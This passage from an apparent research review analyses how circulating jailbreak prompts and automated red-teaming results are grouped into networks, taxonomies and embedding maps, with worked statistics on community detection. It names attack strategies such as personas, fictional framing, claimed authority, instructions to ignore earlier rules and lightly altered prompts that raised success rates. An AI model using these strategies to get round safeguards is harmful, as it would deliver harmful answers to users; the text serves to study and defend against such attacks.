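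An update to GPT-3.5 in November 2023 helps show how communities relate to weaknesses. The average success rate of the 55 prompts fell to 10.3%, while the rate for plain questions hardly changed. The rate fell below 10% for 39 of the prompts, which must have come from at least eight of the 11 communities. The updated model refused even simple arithmetic when it came with one of the blocked prompts, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognized the prompts themselves. If so, a single safeguard worked across most of the communities, which would be surprising if each community exploited a different weakness.

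Prompts with nearly the same text sometimes had different results. When the researchers lightly altered the most effective prompts, the success rate on the updated model rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. The altered copies were still similar enough to the originals that the network would have linked them.

### What edit distance captures

A check by Chen and colleagues on a similar measure suggests that edit distance is good at detecting copying. They sorted 271,378 attack texts from the game into families by counting shared runs of five characters. An assistant who did not know how the texts had been grouped then read 130 pairs from within families. All of them looked like edited copies, and 98% used the same technique. The assistant also read 30 pairs that had narrowly missed the cut-off for being in the same family. These looked like edited copies too, and 73% shared a technique. Texts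 in the same family are therefore very likely to be related, but texts in different families may also be related.

The measure is much worse at detecting the same idea in different words. In *Do Anything Now*, one persona's name is among the ten most distinctive keywords of four of the 11 communities, so the network split up prompts that shared a central character. Length alone can cause such splits. Prompts average 426 tokens in the unrestricted-persona community and 1,122 in the fixed-opening community. With the usual formula, two texts of these lengths could score at most about 0.38, even if the longer one contained all of the shorter one.

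A community can also contain several strategies, because people copy whole texts. The most widely shared community combined false claims about the model, claimed privileges and instructions to ignore earlier rules. We cannot tell from the network which of these made the prompts work. Sorting prompts by idea produces far fewer groups. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Prompts and Malicious Queries*, found ten patterns in five categories among 448 circulating jailbreaks.

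The 131 communities are therefore closer to family trees of texts than to groups of attacks that exploit the same weakness. Even as family trees they are incomplete, because a link doesn't show which text came first or whether both derive from a third. Chen and colleagues likewise say that their own families "do not establish descent". A map of shared weaknesses would need co-success edges. *Do Anything Now* tested 55 prompts in 13 scenarios on six models, which produced the data for a small map of this kind, but the researchers used the results to compare success rates and did not draw a second network.

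### Later studies of prompts in circulation

Later studies have tracked circulating jailbreaks mostly without networks. *JailbreakHunter* (2024), a tool for searching chat logs, lists the known jailbreaks most similar to a given message, which helps an analyst recognize a copy but does not group the jailbreaks. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreaks in real conversations were not significantly more complex than ordinary messages, and that this did not change over time. The growing length of the prompts in *Do Anything Now* may therefore reflect what people post online more than what they send to chatbots.

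Piet and colleagues measured how quickly jailbreaks changed during 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of their data, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining the detector every week on its own past classifications kept the share at about 0.3%, which suggests that most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones. This fits with people editing one another's texts. However, part of the dataset was drawn repeatedly from one website in proportion to users' votes, so the sampling method itself makes popular texts recur.

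The game that Chen and colleagues studied comes closest to recording an actual family tree, because it shows which players received a text before first using it. They found 3,896 such cases. In 18% of them, the sender had also received the text from someone else, and the longest chain ran through seven players.

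## What does adding a layer of model responses contribute?

Co-success edges record only whether attacks worked. When an attack fails, the model may have refused the request or misunderstood it, and a developer would want to know which. A map can include this information by adding nodes for types of model response and linking each attack strategy to the responses that usually follow it.

STAR-Teaming, an automated red-teaming system by Jung and colleagues, combines strategies and responses in this way. It treats the tested model as a black box, using only its outputs. Several AI agents work together, and a "Strategy-Response Multiplex Network" helps select the strategies they try. Jung and colleagues argue that the network makes a model's weaknesses easier to interpret than a high-dimensional embedding space does, and that sorting the search space into communities with similar meanings avoids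 searching the same areas repeatedly. They report a higher attack success rate than existing methods, with less computation.

### What the success rate leaves out

Suppose a tester tries each of three groups of strategies 100 times on one model and sorts the responses into three kinds. The counts are invented.

| Strategy group | Refusal | Misread request | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional scene | 85 | 5 | 10 |
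| Rare language | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Assumed persona | 60 | 10 | 30 |

The fictional scene and the rare language both have an attack success rate of 10%. But the model refuses most of the fictional-scene prompts, while it fails to understand most of the rare-language prompts. A later version that understands the language better might therefore give many more harmful answers.

The persona succeeds three times as often as the scene, but both mostly lead to refusals. The overlap between two strategies is the sum of the smaller count in each column. It is 75 out of 100 for the scene and the persona (60 + 5 + 10), and 35 for the scene and the rare language (20 + 5 + 10). An analyst could use these overlaps as edge weights between strategies.

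What a layer of responses adds depends on how the analyst groups them. Grouping them by embedding may sort them by topic, because a refusal to help with fraud and a full answer about fraud share many words. The links would then mostly show which requests testers had paired with each strategy. Helm and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model the same prompts.

### Fitting the links to a log of trials

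Once both layers have communities, an analyst can record the links between them in a matrix, J, with a row for each strategy community and a column for each response community. Statistical physics offers a standard way to turn a row into predictions, although STAR-Teaming's own formula may differ:

P(b | a) = exp(J_ab) / Σ_c exp(J_ac)

P(b | a) is the probability that a strategy from community a leads to a response from community b, and the sum runs over all response communities c. For a row with the entries 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

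Physicists call this an energy-based model. The energy of a pair is −J_ab, and pairs with lower energy occur more often. Some versions also multiply every entry by a number called the inverse temperature. Raising it from 1 to 2 would change the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Doubling every entry would have the same effect, so the inverse temperature and the entries cannot be estimated separately from a log of trials. *Inverse statistical problems* (Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg, 2017) therefore absorbs the temperature into the other parameters.

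*Inverse Ising techniques to infer underlying mechanisms from data* (2020) reviews the inverse Ising problem, which is closely related to fitting J. The Ising model describes small magnets that each point up or down, with couplings that make pairs of them tend to point the same way or opposite ways. Physicists normally start from the couplings and work out how often the magnets line up, while in the inverse problem they observe how often the magnets line up and infer the couplings. For a log of attacks, the variables would be yes-or-no facts about each trial, such as whether the attacker used a persona and whether the model refused. The review lists logistic regression among the problem's other names, so much of the method will be familiar to statisticians.

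The analyst fits J by finding the entries that make the logged responses most probable. With one strategy per trial, the best fit predicts exactly the observed share of each response. Only differences within a row matter, because adding the same number to every entry in it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The analyst therefore has to fix one column, for example by setting refusals to 0. The rare language in the invented log then has entries of 0, ln(70/20) = 1.25 and ln(10/20) = −0.69. The persona's entry for harmful answers is also −0.69, because it too leads to half as many harmful answers as refusals. But the persona's success rate is 30% and the rare language's is 10%, so comparing single entries between rows can be misleading.

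The fitting is reliable because it minimises a convex function, the negative logarithm of the probability of the logged responses. This function has no separate dips where a program could get stuck, so two analysts with the same log and the same communities will get the same predictions, wherever their programs start. *Statistical mechanics of the inverse Ising problem and the optimal objective function* (2016) reports that convex methods have been very successful for the inverse Ising problem. However, convexity does not make the log representative, nor does it ensure that analysts use the same communities. Leiden makes random choices, so two runs may divide the strategies differently, and each division has its own best J.

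### Separating strategies that attackers combine

When every trial uses one strategy, J contains nothing that the table of counts does not. The fit becomes more useful when attackers combine strategies, as they often did in the *Guarding the Guardrails* challenge. This second invented log has two strategies:

| Strategies in the prompt | Trials | Harmful answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 10 | 10% |
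| Persona only | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Claimed authority only | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Both | 80 | 40 | 50% |

Prompts with claimed authority produced harmful answers 42% of the time, compared with 17% for prompts without it, but only because claimed authority usually appears together with a persona. Adding claimed authority makes no difference to prompts that have a persona or to those that don't.

A model in which each strategy adds a fixed amount, its coupling, to the log odds of a harmful answer recovers this. The coupling is 2.20 for the persona, which multiplies the odds by nine, and 0 for claimed authority. *Inverse Ising techniques to infer underlying mechanisms from data* explains one way to approximate the couplings in larger problems, by inverting the correlation matrix. The inversion can remove correlations that arise only through a third variable.

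Neither method can correct for a variable that is missing from the log. Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg give the example of two recorded neurons that may fire together because both receive signals from an unrecorded one. In a log of attacks, the missing variable may be the request. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 60% of mild requests and 10% of severe ones, whatever the strategy. A strategy tried on 80 mild and 20 severe requests will succeed about 50 times, while one tried on 20 mild and 80 severe requests will succeed about 20 times. The fit would show a large difference between two equally effective strategies.

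Neuroscientists have dealt with a similar problem by letting some terms in their statistical model depend on the stimulus. Someone analyzing attacks could add a term for each request, much as Chang and colleagues subtract each request's difficulty. Even then, a high coupling would not identify a mechanism inside the language model. Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg make the same point about neurons, where couplings describe statistical dependencies rather than physical connections.

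### What a thousand numbers can hold

With 40 strategy communities and 25 response communities, J has 1,000 entries. If each embedding has 1,000 numbers, the embeddings of 500 strategies have 500,000. J is also easier to interpret because each entry concerns one kind of attack and one kind of response, whereas a single number in an embedding usually has no clear meaning.

The disadvantage is that J treats all strategies in a community as interchangeable. For example, a single row for the profane personas in *Do Anything Now* would hide how much their success rates differed.

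A model of similar size has worked well in neuroscience. One study in the review by Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg recorded whether each of 40 neurons in a salamander's retina fired in each 20-millisecond interval. Forty neurons have about a trillion possible firing patterns, but the model needs only 820 numbers, one for each neuron and one for each of the 780 pairs. Other studies found that models of this kind, fitted only to single neurons and pairs, also matched the joint firing of three neurons well.

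The approach has limits that probably apply to attacks as well. With about 100 neurons, pairwise couplings were no longer enough, so researchers added terms for triplets. A log of attacks would require similar terms if combining two strategies had a much larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. The results also depended on the length of the time interval, since more neurons fire together in a longer one. For attacks, the corresponding choice is how finely to divide the strategies and responses.

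Finer divisions need more trials. If a tester spreads 5,000 trials evenly over 40 strategy communities, each gets 125. A response with a true probability of 4% will appear five times on average in a community's row, but counts from one to nine would not be surprising. If it appears only once, its entry will be about 1.6 too low. If it never appears, the best-fitting entry is minus infinity.

Analysts can prevent such extreme values by penalising large entries. The problem remains convex, but the penalty pulls poorly tested entries toward a neutral value. A neutral entry may therefore mean either that a strategy makes no difference or that hardly anyone has tried it, so the map should also show the number of trials.

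### Is it a multiplex network?

*Multilayer Networks* (Kivelä, Arenas and colleagues, 2013) traces the word "multiplex" to sociology, where it describes networks with several types of tie. Its example is a set of 1930s diagrams showing six kinds of interaction among the same 14 people in a bank-wiring room.

Later definitions differ in how many nodes the layers must share. *Node and layer eigenvector centralities for multiplex networks* (2017) requires every layer to contain the same nodes, as Battiston and colleagues do. *Graphlets in multilayer networks* (2021) requires only that each layer share at least one node with another layer, and it allows links between layers only if they join copies of the same node.

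The name of STAR-Teaming's network suggests that one layer holds strategies and the other holds responses. If so, the network meets neither definition, because no strategy is also a response and every link between the layers joins two different things. Such a network is multilayer, and an analyst could also describe it as two networks joined by a bipartite one. Kivelä and colleagues complain that researchers use the same words for different objects, so the label alone is not a serious problem.

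The difference affects which methods an analyst can use. Mucha and colleagues' coupled version of modularity gives a higher score when copies of a node are grouped together, but these two layers have no copies. An analyst also cannot directly compare the two layers to see whether strategies with similar wording have similar effects.

An analyst could build a true multiplex network from the same data in at least two ways. The first is to link strategies by the overlap in their responses, as in the first invented log, and put these links in a second layer over the same strategies. The second is to make each logged trial a node, then link trials that used similar strategies in one layer and trials that got similar responses in the other.

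### Adding new strategies to the map

A map for continued testing has to include new strategies as testers find them. One possible rule is to accept a new community only if it raises modularity, but this can favor near-copies over a new strategy that may well be more informative. The earlier network of six strategies, with two triangles joined by one edge, has a modularity of 0.357. If testers add three near-copies of a new template, linked only to one another, modularity rises to 0.565, so they would accept the copies. If they instead add a single strategy unlike any in the collection, it has no edges and modularity stays at 0.357, so they would reject it.

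It might be better to compare modularity across the possible placements of the new strategies in the enlarged network. Suppose two new strategies are similar enough to be linked, and each also has one link to a different triangle. Modularity is 0.34 if the two form their own community and 0.30 if each joins the triangle it is linked to. The comparison favours a new community, even though modularity was higher before the strategies were added. It still can't place a strategy that has no edges, because every placement gives the same score.

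### Does higher attack success show that the map is accurate?

The success rates that Jung and colleagues report are evidence that STAR-Teaming as a whole searches well. They are weaker evidence that its network correctly describes a model's weaknesses, because avoiding near-copies can improve a search even if the network contains no information about the model.

Suppose a collection has 91 copies of a template that never works and nine other prompts, each using a different strategy, three of which work. A tester who picks five prompts at random has about a 14% chance of including a working one. If the tester instead sorts the collection into ten groups, one for the copies and one for each other strategy, and picks one prompt from each of five random groups, the chance rises to 92%. This sorting requires only the text of the prompts. Conversely, an accurate map may not improve a search if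 one strategy works better than the others on every request.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing parts of the network and rerunning the system. Removing the whole network would show how much it contributes, but not why. A more informative test would keep the communities but shuffle the links between strategies and responses. If the success rate stayed the same, the gain would probably come from avoiding repetition rather than from information about how the model responds.

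Predicting the responses in new trials would test the map more directly. If new trials had the same rates as the first invented log, always guessing a refusal would be right 55% of the time, and guessing the most common response for each strategy group would be right 72% of the time. But neither method would ever predict a harmful answer, because harmful answers are not the most common response in any group. Scoring the predicted probabilities is therefore better, for example by checking whether the model gives a harmful answer in about 30% of the trials where the map predicts a 30% chance of one.

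The trials for this test should not all come from the system's own search. A system that favours strategies with good records will collect little data on the others. A strategy that works 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing in its first five trials, and if the system then stops trying it, the map will show a strong defence where there is a weakness. Testers could reduce this risk by choosing some strategies at random, but that would probably lower the attack success rate, so the system with the most successful attacks might not produce the best map.

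## How can one tell whether the communities are real?

Algorithms such as Louvain and Leiden divide any network into communities, even one with random links, so finding communities among attacks is not evidence that the attacks fall into distinct groups. Fortunato and Hric (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, call community detection an ill-defined problem because researchers have no shared definition of a community or standard way to validate one. But several common errors are well understood, and an analyst can check for them.

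### Comparing the score with chance

An algorithm that searches for communities will find a division with a good modularity score even in a network without groups, because it compares a huge number of divisions and keeps the best one it finds. Modularity subtracts the share of links that chance would put inside each community, but this correction only works for a division chosen in advance, so a clearly positive score is not enough to show that the communities are real.

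Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral calculated the size of this effect in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*. In one example, a network has 200 nodes and each pair has a 2% chance of a link, which gives about 400 links. If the nodes were split at random into seven equal groups, each group would contain about 8 links. But there are so many possible divisions that one of them typically has about 36 links in each group. That division has a modularity of about 0.49 (7 × 36/400 − 1/7), above the range of 0.3 to 0.4 that usually counts as a sign of real communities.

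Guimerà and colleagues conclude that analysts should always compare a network's modularity with that of a random one. An analyst can do this by making many copies of the network with the links shuffled but every node's degree kept, running the same algorithm on each, and counting how often a copy scores as high as the original. Peixoto (2021) warns that passing this test does not validate the division itself. For example, a network with one real cluster of 20 attacks and 180 other attacks linked at random could score higher than every shuffled copy, even though most of the communities on the map would be noise.

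Random links are also too easy a comparison for similarity networks. Suppose 200 texts form a row in which each text is an edited copy of the one before, and each is similar enough to link to the two texts before it and the two after it. This network also has about 400 links, and a formula from Guimerà and colleagues gives it a modularity of about 0.83. Yet the row has no groups, and no place to cut it is better than another. A high score may therefore mean only that the texts vary gradually.

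A stricter test for embeddings is to generate artificial points with the same average and spread as the real ones but no clumps, and link them by the same rule. For co-success edges, the analyst can shuffle which attacks succeed on which models while keeping the total successes for each attack and each model the same.

### How cut-offs create clusters and hubs

Linking attacks by similarity tends to create triangles automatically. If the results of attacks A and B correlate at 0.9, and those of B and C do too, then those of A and C must correlate at 0.62 or more (2 × 0.9² − 1). A network that links every pair correlated above 0.6 must therefore link A and C. The same rule applies to cosine similarity, a common way to compare embeddings. It doesn't apply to randomly placed links, so a similarity network will usually look more clustered than a random one.

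Cut-offs can also create hubs, which are nodes with far more links than most. Suppose that models differ only in how weak they are overall, and that the results of two attacks correlate with this weakness at 0.9 and those of eight others at 0.5. The correlation between any two attacks is the product of these values, which is 0.81 for the first two, 0.25 for any two of the eight, and 0.45 for a mixed pair. With a cut-off of 0.4, the first two attacks link to everything and the other eight link only to those two. A cut-off of 0.2 would link all ten, and one of 0.5 would leave a single link, although the same single factor underlies all three maps. Subtracting each model's overall weakness first, as Chang and colleagues do, would remove the pattern.

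Embeddings are another source of hubs. On a flat map, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others, because any two of them must be at least 60 degrees apart as seen from it. The limit is 12 in three dimensions and 196,560 in 24, and text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions or more. With so many dimensions, most points are also nearly the same distance apart, so small differences decide which is nearest. For example, if an embedding has 1,000 independent, normally distributed coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, points lie about 31.6 from the centre, and the distances between them average 44.7 with a standard deviation of about 1. A point only 30.2 from the centre is on average about 1 closer than usual to all the others, which makes it a near neighbour of very many of them.

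Real embeddings have correlated coordinates, so the effect is probably weaker in practice, but a text could still become a hub just because it is generic. Analysts can limit this by linking two attacks only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. They can also repeat the division at several cut-offs and trust only the communities that appear at all of them.

### Small groups can disappear into larger ones

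Modularity can be higher when clearly separate groups are merged. Fortunato and Barthélemy give the example of a ring of 30 groups, each with five fully linked nodes and one link to each neighbouring group. Merging neighbouring groups into 15 pairs raises modularity from 0.876 to 0.888.

This happens because merging two groups raises modularity whenever they share more links than expected by chance. The expected number is d₁d₂/2m, where d₁ and d₂ are the total degrees of the groups and m is the number of links in the network. In a large network, this can be less than one. In a network of 5,000 links, two fully linked groups of ten strategies have 45 internal links each. If they share one link and each has one other link to the rest of the network, the expected number is 0.85 (92²/10,000), so that one shared link is enough to merge them. Two fully linked groups of 14 have 91 internal links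 each. If they have few links to other groups, they merge once they share four of the 196 possible links between them.

Fortunato and Barthélemy conclude that any community with fewer than about √(2m) internal links, or 100 in this example, could be a merger of groups with very few links between them. Larger communities can also be mergers, but only if many links connect their parts.

Fortunato and Barthélemy recommend looking inside each community, for instance by running the algorithm on it separately. This split 9 communities into 57 in a network of yeast genes, and 4 into 15 in a worm's nervous system. The method can split communities too far because it ignores their links to the rest of the network, so they checked that each part still had more internal links than chance predicts in the full network.

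Another option is to raise the resolution parameter, which favours smaller communities. But *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) found that low values merge small groups and high values split large ones, and that no value avoids both errors when group sizes vary widely. Jailbreak collections probably have this problem, since a few templates have many copies and most have only a few.

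### Many divisions score almost equally well

In the ring of 30 groups, merging any one neighbouring pair changes modularity by only 0.0008. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) shows that networks typically have an exponential number of high-scoring divisions and no clear best one. According to *Selecting representative community partitions under modularity degeneracy* (Grassetti and Mastrandrea, 2026), a network of *k* weakly linked groups has at least 2^(*k*−1) divisions with scores close to the maximum, which is more than 500,000 for 20 groups.

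An analyst should therefore run the algorithm many times and report how well the results agree. Grassetti and Mastrandrea measure agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical divisions and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The index counts the pairs of nodes that both divisions place in the same group and compares this count with the number expected by chance. For six strategies, the division ABC / DEF groups 6 of the 15 pairs, and AB / CDEF groups 7. The two divisions would share 6 × 7/15 = 2.8 pairs on average by chance, and they share 4. The index divides the excess, 1.2, by its maximum, (6 + 7)/2 − 2.8 = 3.7, which gives 0.32. Moving one strategy out of six therefore lowers the index from 1 to 0.32.

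Grassetti and Mastrandrea run Louvain repeatedly and select the division that agrees best with all the others, using modularity only to break ties. If the average agreement is low, even this most representative division is unreliable, and the share of runs that put each pair of attacks together would be more informative. High agreement doesn't prove that the communities are real, since Peixoto notes that repeated runs can agree on communities in a random network. The shuffled networks therefore need the same stability test as the real one.

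### Describing a network or explaining it

Peixoto argues that many of these problems come from using descriptive methods to answer inferential questions. Descriptive methods, such as maximising modularity, find divisions with a certain property, regardless of how the links arose. Inferential methods use a model of how the links arose to infer which communities the evidence supports. To tell which kind a project needs, Peixoto suggests asking whether its conclusions would change if the network turned out to be random. Using communities to decide which of 1,405 jailbreaks to read first is mainly a descriptive task. The claim that the prompts in a community exploit the same weakness is inferential, because it would not hold if the links were random.

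The best-known inferential method is the stochastic block model. In this model, the probability of a link between two nodes depends only on which communities they belong to. In a simple version, the probability has one value for two nodes in the same community and another for two nodes in different communities.

The earlier network of six strategies consists of two triangles joined by one link. If every value of the two probabilities is equally likely beforehand, this network is about 163 times more probable under the division ABC / DEF than under a model with no groups. But there are 202 ways to divide six strategies into more than one group. If the analyst gives "no groups" a prior probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over these divisions, ABC / DEF ends up slightly less probable than no groups, at odds of 163 to 202. One cannot tell from the division's modularity of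 0.357 that six strategies are too few to support it.

Peixoto recommends inferential methods in general, but their results depend on the model. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) show this in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, using a well-known network of 34 karate club members who split into two factions. The basic block model favours a division into leaders and followers, while a version that allows for differences in degree favours one closer to the factions. In a network of attacks, the basic model might separate strong attacks from weak ones, because strong attacks have more co-success edges. Block models also treat edges as independent once the communities are known, which is wrong for similarity edges because two of them can force a third. Block models may therefore also find groups in a row of gradually changing texts.

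Peel and colleagues prove that analysts can't settle such choices from the network alone, since different processes with different true communities can produce the same links. They also prove that no method is best on average across all possible community detection problems. A method can still do better on a particular kind of problem, so analysts have to justify their choice by what they know about how the links arose.

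### Do known categories settle the question?

A match between the communities in a map of attacks and the categories of a taxonomy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good division.

Communities can be real without matching known categories, because the two may describe different things. Peel and colleagues list four possible reasons for a mismatch: the categories are unrelated to the links, the categories and communities capture different aspects of the network, the network has no detectable communities, or the algorithm performed badly. Researchers usually assume that the algorithm performed badly. For the same karate club network, someone with a list of the factions would conclude that the model allowing for degree is better, while someone with a list of the club's officers might prefer the basic model.

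A match between communities and labels is not enough to show that the communities are real, because the labels may have influenced the links. Evmenova and Chunaev tested their methods on a network of political blogs, in which one layer kept only the links between blogs with the same political leaning. Communities in that layer will match political leanings by construction. An attack network has the same problem if a language model assigns each prompt a tactic and the analyst then links prompts with similar tactics. Comparing the communities with tactic labels from the same model would mostly test whether the model labels prompts consistently.

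Categories can still help explain a network. Peel and colleagues propose a test that measures how well the categories describe the links under a block model, then compares the result with those from shuffled labels. A taxonomy that passes has some relation to the links, even if the best communities differ from its categories.

### What goes wrong when layers are merged

Merging several kinds of edge into one network can create communities that exist in none of them. Evmenova and Chunaev derived a formula that shows why. If every layer has a total edge weight of 1, the modularity of the merged network is

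Q_merged = Σ α_l Q_l + ¼ Σ Var(d_k)

The first sum runs over the layers. α_l is the share of the total weight that the analyst gives to layer l, and Q_l is the modularity of the division in that layer. The second sum runs over the communities. Var(d_k) is the weighted variance of community k's total degree across layers. This term is never negative, and it is largest when communities have most of their links in different layers.

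One of their examples, applied to attacks, has four strategies. A and B have similar wording, C and D succeed together, and the strategies have no other edges. No division of either layer scores above 0, but dividing the merged network into AB and CD scores 0.5, all of which comes from the variance term. The map would show two equally convincing communities without showing that similar wording connects A and B while shared success connects C and D.

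Merging can also suggest connections that do not exist. If A is worded like B, and B succeeds together with C, the merged network has a path from A to C even though they have nothing in common. Battiston and colleagues warn that merging may create artificial links and distort measures of which nodes are central. But they also note that some communities appear only when layers are combined, so keeping the layers apart can hide real structure. A reasonable compromise is to report the modularity of the final division in every layer. For the four strategies, this would have shown a modularity of zero in two layers.

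When the layers are divided first and the results combined afterwards, the final communities can depend on which of several equally good divisions is chosen for a layer. In a five-node example from Evmenova and Chunaev, one layer had eight such divisions. Their method also strengthens the links inside each layer's communities before combining the layers, so its scores are not comparable with those of the other methods.

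A high score is also a poor guide to how much weight each layer should get. In Evmenova and Chunaev's test on scientific papers, citations alone scored higher than an equal mix of citations and shared words, but the resulting communities matched the papers' subjects less closely. The adjusted Rand index was 0.23 to 0.26 for citations alone and 0.38 to 0.45 for the equal mix.

The opposite error is to treat a network as one layer when its links have several causes. *Multilayer network science* (2025) describes block models that can test whether hidden layers explain a single network better than one layer does. In a network of attacks, such a test might show that some similarity edges come from copied text and others from a shared topic.

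### Checking the published attack networks

*Do Anything Now* reports enough detail for a partial check. Its network of 1,405 prompts and about 4,500 links has a modularity of 0.851. The formulas of Guimerà and colleagues give about 0.43 for a random network of this size, and about 0.92 for a row of texts in which each is linked to the three on either side. The links are therefore far from random, but the score alone can't rule out gradual variation, because such a row scores high without having separate groups.

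Jung and colleagues report that experiments support the effectiveness and explainability of STAR-Teaming's network. Those results do not establish whether its communities are real. The last column of the table lists what each check would involve.

| Check | *Do Anything Now* | STAR-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Reported score of 0.851 is well above random, but below that of a row of texts | Shuffle the links within each layer and divide again |
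| Hidden mergers | Communities with fewer than about 95 internal links could be mergers | Look for groups inside each community |
| Stability | Four algorithms found 127 to 140 communities, but similar counts do not mean similar groups | Compare the communities, and the fitted matrix J, over repeated runs |
| Cut-off | The four algorithms all used 0.5 | Vary the rule for linking strategies and the rule for linking responses |
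| Layers | Only one kind of edge | Score the strategy and response layers separately |

The cut-off probably matters most for *Do Anything Now*. Of its 131 communities, 119 have fewer than nine prompts and so at most 28 internal links each. Louvain would normally merge two communities that small if even one link joined them, so most of them must have had no links to one another. The four algorithms may have found similar numbers of communities largely because the cut-off had already broken the network into pieces. Repeating the analysis at 0.4 and 0.6 would show how many of the pieces depend on the cut-off.

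## What does a network show that a taxonomy or an embedding map does not?

Taxonomies and embedding maps can usually organize attacks from their texts alone. A network with co-success edges takes more work, because testers must try every attack on the same requests or models. Even if its communities pass every check for being real, the extra tests are worthwhile only if the network shows something that taxonomies and embedding maps leave out.

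### How researchers make and use taxonomies

Researchers build most jailbreak taxonomies by collecting categories from earlier papers, merging those that overlap and revising the result when real prompts do not fit. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. Their nine tasks included getting the model to give biased answers or reveal a secret word. The researchers used the 1,364 dialogues, 185 of which were successful attacks, to refine categories from the literature. The taxonomy has seven families, which contain 31 techniques, some with variants of their own. Persuasion, for instance, has six techniques, including appeals to authority, emotional appeals and false urgency.

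Shared names help people compare results, and they can also help a program detect jailbreaks. The researchers asked GPT-5 whether the user in each of 91 dialogues was attempting a jailbreak. It recognized 60 attempts without the taxonomy and 71 with the taxonomy in its instructions. All 91 were successful jailbreaks, so the test does not show whether the taxonomy also made GPT-5 flag harmless conversations. GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques, finding on average 22% of the annotators' family labels without the taxonomy and 26% with it.

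A taxonomy also makes a benchmark's choice of attacks easier to scrutinize. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that without one, outsiders cannot tell why a benchmark includes some attacks and omits others. Widely publicized styles can then crowd out less visible ones. The taxonomy they developed for the consortium MLCommons has four families, eight categories and 17 leaves (the lowest-level categories). Maple and colleagues used it to select twelve attacks for the benchmark they published in October 2026, with at least one from each of the eight categories. Because each attack belongs to exactly one leaf, at least five leaves have no attack. Readers can work this out even though MLCommons keeps the attacks secret, partly to stop developers from training their models on them.

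A taxonomy can include categories of attack that nobody has tested yet, so its empty categories can show gaps in testing. A network has no direct equivalent because its nodes are attacks that somebody has already collected.

### Prompts that combine strategies

A tree gives each attack one place, but attackers often combine strategies, as they did in the Sapienza challenge. The "Do Anything Now" prompts, for example, pair a fictional frame with instructions that give the model conflicting goals, and these techniques belong to different families.

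The MLCommons benchmark assigns each attack to the leaf of its dominant mechanism. This makes the classification easier to reproduce and avoids counting an attack twice, but it does not record a second strategy. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks into three groups by the weakness in training they exploit, and adds a fourth for "mixed attacks" that combine at least two of them. The mixed label does not show which groups an attack combines. That is tolerable with three groups, which allow only four combinations, but the seven Sapienza families would allow 120 (2^7 − 8).

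In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review paper), Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead give an attack every label that applies. They reviewed 272 studies and built three linked taxonomies, which cover attack methods, defences and the model weaknesses that attacks exploit. One attack they tested has three method labels, including splitting up a request and concealing its purpose, and three weakness labels.

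A table of attacks and labels like this is already a bipartite network, with attacks on one side and labels on the other. Combined strategies are therefore a problem for tree-shaped taxonomies but not for taxonomies in general, and researchers can solve it without running any tests.

However, even several labels are a poor guide to how an attack behaves. *SoK* (2026), a separate review of jailbreaks over several messages, notes that attacks with the same label share an objective but can work quite differently. Category averages can also depend on a single attack, as Hong and colleagues found when they tested 20 attacks on 11 models. On models they could reach only through an online interface, attacks that disguise or transform a request were 2.3 percentage points ahead, but fell 1.7 points behind when the researchers left out one of the five attacks in the group. On models they could run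 themselves, attacks that use a language model to search for prompts went from 3.9 points ahead to 2.0 points behind when one attack was left out of that group.

### Embedding maps and flat pictures

An embedding map does not need categories in advance. The 2024 study *WildTeaming at Scale* embedded descriptions of tactics that GPT-4 had extracted and grouped similar ones into about 5,700 clusters, whereas the Sapienza taxonomy has a few dozen techniques. Embedding a new tactic's description gives it a position on the map, and a tactic that combines two ideas can lie between them. However, two tactics may lie close together only because GPT-4 described them in similar terms.

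An analyst can also embed a model's activations instead of text. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) look for new attack strategies in activations in *STAR*, a different system from STAR-Teaming, because they argue that automated red teaming on text tends to produce prompts with similar meanings. They report attacks that are more successful and more varied.

Activations also contain some information about outcomes. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), classifiers that read a model's activations on a prompt predicted with high accuracy whether the jailbreak would succeed. But the relevant part of the activations may be small. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes jailbreaks as causing subtle, structured changes on top of otherwise normal processing. A map of full activations might therefore mostly show what the requests are about. Comparing activations for the same request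 with and without a jailbreak, as *Understanding Jailbreak Success* did, reduces this problem.

An embedding map is usually drawn in two dimensions, which cannot preserve all the distances between attacks. In three dimensions, four attacks that are all equally different from one another can form a pyramid with equal edges. On a page, the largest distance between two of them must be at least 41% greater than the smallest. The distortion is worse when the embedding has many dimensions. If 100 coordinates vary equally and independently, a plot of any two of them keeps 2% of the average squared distance, so two attacks that overlap in the plot may be far apart in the embedding. Many plotting programs instead try to keep close neighbours together, which makes the gaps between clusters, and often the sizes of the clusters, unreliable.

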